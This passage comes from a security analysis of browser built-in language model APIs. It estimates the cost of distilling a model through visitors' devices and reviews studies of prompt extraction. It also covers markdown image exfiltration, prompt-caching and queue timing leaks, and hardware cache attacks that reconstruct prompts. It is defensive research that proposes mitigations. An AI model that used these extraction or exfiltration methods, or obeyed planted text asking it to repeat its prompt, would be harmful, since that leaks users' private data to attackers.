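or just under 17 hours. Without a graphics processor, at 3.7 seconds per prompt, it would take about 44 hours. The 10,000 queries in Liu and colleagues' largest test would take less than four hours on the faster setup.

This comparison still makes extraction through visitors look easier than it is, because it assumes that all of them have the model. If only a fifth do, as in the earlier example of unpaid computation, the site needs 5,000 visits. Some visitors will also leave in the middle of an answer, and a researcher could find the script because it runs in public. The owner can work in private on their own laptop and adjust the sampling settings through an extension. With the model file, they can also record every score.

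The conclusion also holds for a much larger project. Ten million answers would take one laptop about 162 days, but a hundred rented computers of the same speed would need less than two days. Collecting the answers through a website would take more than 230,000 one-minute visits from people with suitable machines.

### When visitors' devices would help

Visitors are useful to an attacker when they have access to a model that the attacker can't easily get. A model that runs only on one maker's phones does not qualify, even if protected memory hides its weights, because the attacker can buy a phone. Visitors would help only if the model differed from one device to the next, for example because it had learned from the device owner's messages. Chromium's guidelines tell engineers to treat weights trained on a device as sensitive because they may contain information about the person using it. An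 attacker would extract such a model mainly to profile the device's owner. Chrome's built-in model is not of this kind, since Google does not train it on local user data.

Using visitors' accounts is a more realistic case, because the Prompt API's explainer, as Grant (2025) quoted it, lets browsers use cloud models instead of on-device ones. An attacker would then have no model file to copy. If each visitor's prompts ran under that visitor's own account, a thousand visitors would supply 43,000 answers from a thousand accounts.

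This would weaken the provider's defences. Suppose the provider investigates any account that sends more than 1,000 prompts a day. An attacker with one account would need 43 days to finish without exceeding that limit, whereas visitors who send 43 prompts each would finish in a day and stay far below it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats distillation through many accounts as the modern form of the threat. An attacker could also open 43 accounts instead of using visitors, so the visitors matter most where accounts are expensive or the provider checks identities.

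The browser can identify the site that sent each prompt, so it could report the site to the provider, which could then count prompts by site as well as by account. A thousand people sending unrelated exam questions from the same recipe blog would then stand out. An attacker could use an advertising script to spread the prompts over many sites, though each site would increase the risk of discovery. Reporting the site would also reveal more to the provider about what its users read.

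### Why a content attacker can hardly extract a model

Distillation needs pairs of prompts and answers. A content attacker, such as the rival bootmaker's reviewer, normally sees neither in full, so they have almost nothing to train on, however many reviews they plant.

The exception is an application that publishes the model's answers, such as a site that uses it to reply to comments. The attacker can post a comment and read the reply, but the reply also reflects the site's instructions and whatever else is in the prompt. Collecting a thousand answers would require a thousand comments, which a moderator would probably notice. An attacker with the model installed on a laptop could collect the same number in about 23 minutes.

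An attacker can't get the weights by planting text either, because the model can't read its own weights and so can't write them out. It can repeat the developer's instructions because they are part of the text it reads.

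## Learning another party's prompts

A prompt can contain text its owner wants to keep from outsiders, such as a company's instructions to the model or a visitor's private messages. A content attacker may be able to make the model repeat that text. A calling attacker on one site could also measure delays, or traces the model leaves in the hardware, to try to learn what another site has asked the same built-in model.

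### Making the model repeat its prompt

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito measured how readily models reveal hidden instructions. They gave 11 models secret prompts and sent each model up to 105 short requests to reveal its prompt. Another model compared the replies to choose the one most likely to be genuine, since separate replies rarely agree on an invented prompt. An attack counted as successful if the chosen reply contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Average success rates ranged from 68% on Alpaca-7B to 95% on Llama-2-chat-70B. On GPT-4 the rate was 86%, at a cost of less than a dollar per prompt.

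Some of these models, including GPT-4, receive the system message separately from the user's message, but this did not keep the system message secret. The Prompt API's format also provides for this separation. In tests that continued into March 2024, the researchers also got several commercial chatbots to reveal what appeared to be their instructions. For Claude 3, they could compare the result with a published version of its instructions.

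The models in that study are old, and newer evidence for small models is indirect. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B followed every simple planted instruction in a text task, and an instruction to repeat earlier text is also simple. None of the studies discussed here measured prompt extraction on Gemini Nano.

Zhang and colleagues played the part of a user, who reads every answer and can try again. A content attacker can usually do neither, so

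Pr[leak] = Pr[y contains the secret] × Pr[the attacker can read y | y contains the secret]

On the page that summarises boot reviews, the second factor is close to zero. A planted review might make the model print the shop's instructions, but they would appear only on the shopper's screen. The factor is much higher if the application posts the model's answers publicly or, like Mint's extensions, gives the model a tool that sends data out.

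An answer's formatting can also leak words from the prompt to another server. If the answer links to an image and the page displays it, the browser requests the image from the server in the link, and the link can include words from the prompt. According to *Writing Assistance APIs*, the Summarizer API by default returns Markdown, a text format that allows images. Developers can prevent this leak by displaying answers as plain text or by limiting which servers the page can load images from.

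Extracting the developer's instructions from the model is seldom worth the effort, because any visitor can read them in the page's JavaScript, and an extension's users can find them in its code on their disk.

The user's data is a better target. Suppose a webmail page gives the model a whole inbox and asks which messages are urgent. An attacker can get text into that prompt by sending an email, and the same prompt contains messages from everyone else who has written to the user. A response constraint would limit how much could leak, since a true-or-false answer carries at most one bit, whereas sixteen random digits, about the length of a card number, carry about 53 bits.

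### The rule against remembering user input

If the built-in model retained what other sites had sent it, an attacker with access to the model could prompt it to reveal that input. *Writing Assistance APIs* rules this out by banning both training models on user input and storing that input where models could retrieve it later. The ban includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches stored documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt.

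The rule was written for the summarizer, writer and rewriter, but the Chrome team has given a similar assurance for the Prompt API. The draft also applies the rule to models that come with the operating system, though it says browsers may have less control over them. For example, an assistant that learned from a user's documents could not safely answer prompts from websites.

Browsers also have to keep each site's conversation in a separate session. Chromium's guidelines call for this because Chrome will reuse large models for several purposes. But the same passage warns that side channels, which it does not name, will probably exist and could leak some information about earlier inputs. The warning matters because preventing the disclosure of user information between origins is one of the guidelines' two main goals.

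### Reused computation for shared beginnings

In most chat models, the results computed for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The software running the model can therefore save these results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. This is called prompt caching, and it makes the answer start sooner. An attacker who sends a prompt and notices the faster start can infer that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

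Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for this effect at 17 companies that host models. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for prompts like the second with 250 for entirely new prompts. In September and October 2024, they found caching at eight companies, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. An attacker could usually distinguish cached prompts from new ones with an average precision of around 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5. At least five companies made changes after the researchers contacted them.

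Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. The review *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) states that attackers may be able to reconstruct a victim's entire prompt from these timings. Gu and colleagues tried to do this one token at a time and failed. They could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong guess ruined the rest of the reconstruction. Each test also put the attacker's own guess in the cache, which spoiled any repeat measurement. An earlier simulation by other researchers succeeded, but it needed over 200 measurements per token and a way to clear the cache, and it ran without network delays.

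For this to work between websites, a browser would have to store results from one site's prompt and reuse them for another site. None of the studies discussed here shows a browser doing so. If a browser did, the attacker would face no network delays, as in the simulation. On a computer that processes 1,000 prompt tokens per second (an assumed speed), reusing the results for a prompt's first 1,000 tokens would save one second.

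The easiest prompt beginning to guess would be another site's instructions, because anyone can copy them from its code. For example, a page could start its own session with the instructions from a clinic's symptom checker. A quick answer would suggest that the visitor had recently used the checker, which is itself sensitive. To learn which symptoms they had entered, the page would also have to guess their exact words. That might be feasible if the checker offered a short list of options, but probably not if the visitor had typed freely.

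Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. This would not help in a browser, where all the sites serve the same user. The browser would need to keep a separate cache for each site or delete the cache when a session ends. The draft's ban on storing user input may not require either measure, since prompt caching changes the speed of the model's answers but not their content. Gu and colleagues also suggest delaying answers that use the cache until they are as slow as the others. Users would lose the extra speed, but their computers would still do less work.

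### Waiting for a shared model

*Writing Assistance APIs* describes loading one model and sharing it among pages as a common design. If two pages send prompts at the same time, one may have to wait, and the wait reveals that the other is using the model.

Suppose a visitor has the attacker's page and a health site open in two windows, and the browser handles one prompt at a time. The attacker's page keeps sending a short prompt that normally takes t₀ seconds. When an answer takes t₀ + w seconds, another page has probably used the model for about w seconds. If the model writes v tokens per second, the other page's answer had at most about

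m = v · w

tokens. At 20 tokens per second, a five-token answer takes a quarter of a second and a 100-token answer takes five seconds. If the health site tells most people that they need no treatment and gives the rest long advice, the delay could show which answer this visitor received.

The attacker would not learn any of the prompt's words or which site sent it. Other programs also slow the model down, so the estimate would be rough. The studies discussed here did not test this attack on a browser's model. The attack requires a shared queue or shared processing time, and a browser that lets both pages use the model at once.

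Some measures the draft suggests to stop one page from slowing another could make the leak worse. If the browser always served the foreground page first, a background page could tell from its own stalled prompts when the user's current site was using the model. Refusing all prompts from background pages would prevent this unless both pages were visible. A strict rate limit would give the attacker fewer measurements. Where the operating system supplies the model, delays could also reveal that the user was running an AI feature in another application.

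### Cache traces from models running locally

Hardware caches are small, fast memories for recently used data, and different programs often share them. A program can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache another program has used, even though it cannot read that program's data there. Three recent studies used this method to reconstruct text from local language models.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, reconstructed a model's prompts and answers by monitoring the table in which it looks up the numbers that represent each token. Their spy program checked which rows of the table were in the processor's cache. Measured by the edits needed to correct them, the reconstructed answers differed from the originals by 5.2% on average, and the prompts by 17.3%. Prompts were harder to reconstruct because the model looks up their tokens in parallel, so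 the program detects them out of order. The program had to share memory with the model, for instance by opening the same model file, and needed a processor instruction that removes chosen data from the cache. The model also had to do its lookups on the main processor.

Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, did not need to share the model's data. They monitored the later step that converts token numbers back into text. The signal was too weak to identify individual tokens, so they sorted tokens into 64 groups and trained a language model to predict the text from the sequence of groups. Across two collections of ordinary text, another model judged 57% to 93% of the reconstructed answers equivalent in meaning to the originals. The judging was generous; one accepted reconstruction had turned fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into cyanobacteria and fungi.

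In a more realistic test, on the agent program OpenClaw, the attack recovered the meaning of 30% of the opening passages. The spy program had to run on the same processor core as the model. Before the attack, it also had to send its own prompts to the model to learn which traces matched which words. About 250 specially chosen prompts were enough.

Running the model on a graphics processor does not necessarily prevent such leaks. In *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a program on an Apple M1's main processor observed a model on the graphics processor through a cache that the two processors share. It identified the disease or stock symbol in a user's prompt 76% to 95% of the time, choosing from a prepared list of 1,000 diseases or 100 symbols. It also recovered 71% to 89% of the tokens in the answers. The models tested, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, are much smaller than Gemini Nano.

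All three attacks used an ordinary installed program, not a web page, and none targeted Nano. Such a program could probably open Nano's model file. The attack by Gao and colleagues would also require Chrome to share the file's memory and do the lookups on the main processor. A web page can't open the file, choose which processor core it runs on or remove chosen data from the cache.

The Prompt API would, however, let a page collect practice traces. Weiss and colleagues found that the link between words and traces stays the same as long as the model's process keeps running. If Chrome uses one process for several sites, a page could learn that link from its own prompts and apply it to another site's traces. Restarting the process between sites would make what the page learned useless, but the browser would have to load several gigabytes of weights again.

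### Cache attacks from a web page

WebGPU lets web pages observe the graphics processor's cache. In *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser* (2024), Giner, Czerny and colleagues describe attacks that work if a visitor keeps the page open for several minutes, even without clicking anything. They tested the basic methods on 11 graphics cards and carried out the full attacks on Nvidia cards. One detected the timing of a user's keystrokes with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.98. Another recovered an encryption key from a program on the same graphics processor in six minutes. A third received data from a cooperating program on the computer at up to 10.9 kilobytes per second.

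In *WebGPU-SPY*, Ferguson (2024) used a similar attack on Intel's integrated graphics to identify which of 100 popular websites a user was viewing, with 90% precision. Neither study attacked a language model.

Browsers try to prevent cache attacks by withholding precise clocks from pages. Giner and colleagues got around this by having one part of their program count while another read the count. In their view, browsers could block this technique only by removing operations that WebGPU programs use to coordinate their work. Coarse clocks are even less effective against attacks that time prompt caching and queues, because the differences can be tenths of a second or more, as they can in timing used to classify devices.

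To read another site's prompts, a page would have to detect each token's lookup before other data overwrote its trace. A model with 4 GB of weights that writes 20 tokens per second reads about 80 GB per second. If all of this passes through a 4 MB cache, the model replaces the cache's contents in about

4 MB / (80 GB/s) = 0.05 ms

Each measurement in the keystroke attack took up to 15 milliseconds, about 300 times as long. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by recording a separate trace for each lookup. The encryption attack also required many observations of the same key in use, but a visitor's prompt may run only once.

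A page is more likely to be able to tell that a model is running and for how long. The keystroke attack detects when other activity clears much of the cache, and running a language model would also clear much of it. This would reveal roughly as much as the delays in a shared queue. But the page would not need to call the Prompt API, so neither the API's Permissions Policy nor a limit on prompts would stop the attack.

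The researchers proposed that browsers ask for permission before a site uses the graphics processor, as they do for the camera. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Shows Risks of Browsers Giving Websites Access to GPU*, the Chromium team replied that asking users to make security decisions they don't understand doesn't make them safer. AMD denied that the researchers had demonstrated an exploit against its products. The Chromium team's objection is reasonable, because few visitors could judge what a site might learn from a graphics cache. A browser could instead pause other sites' WebGPU programs while the model answers, without asking the user, but games and video effects in other windows would freeze for seconds at a time.
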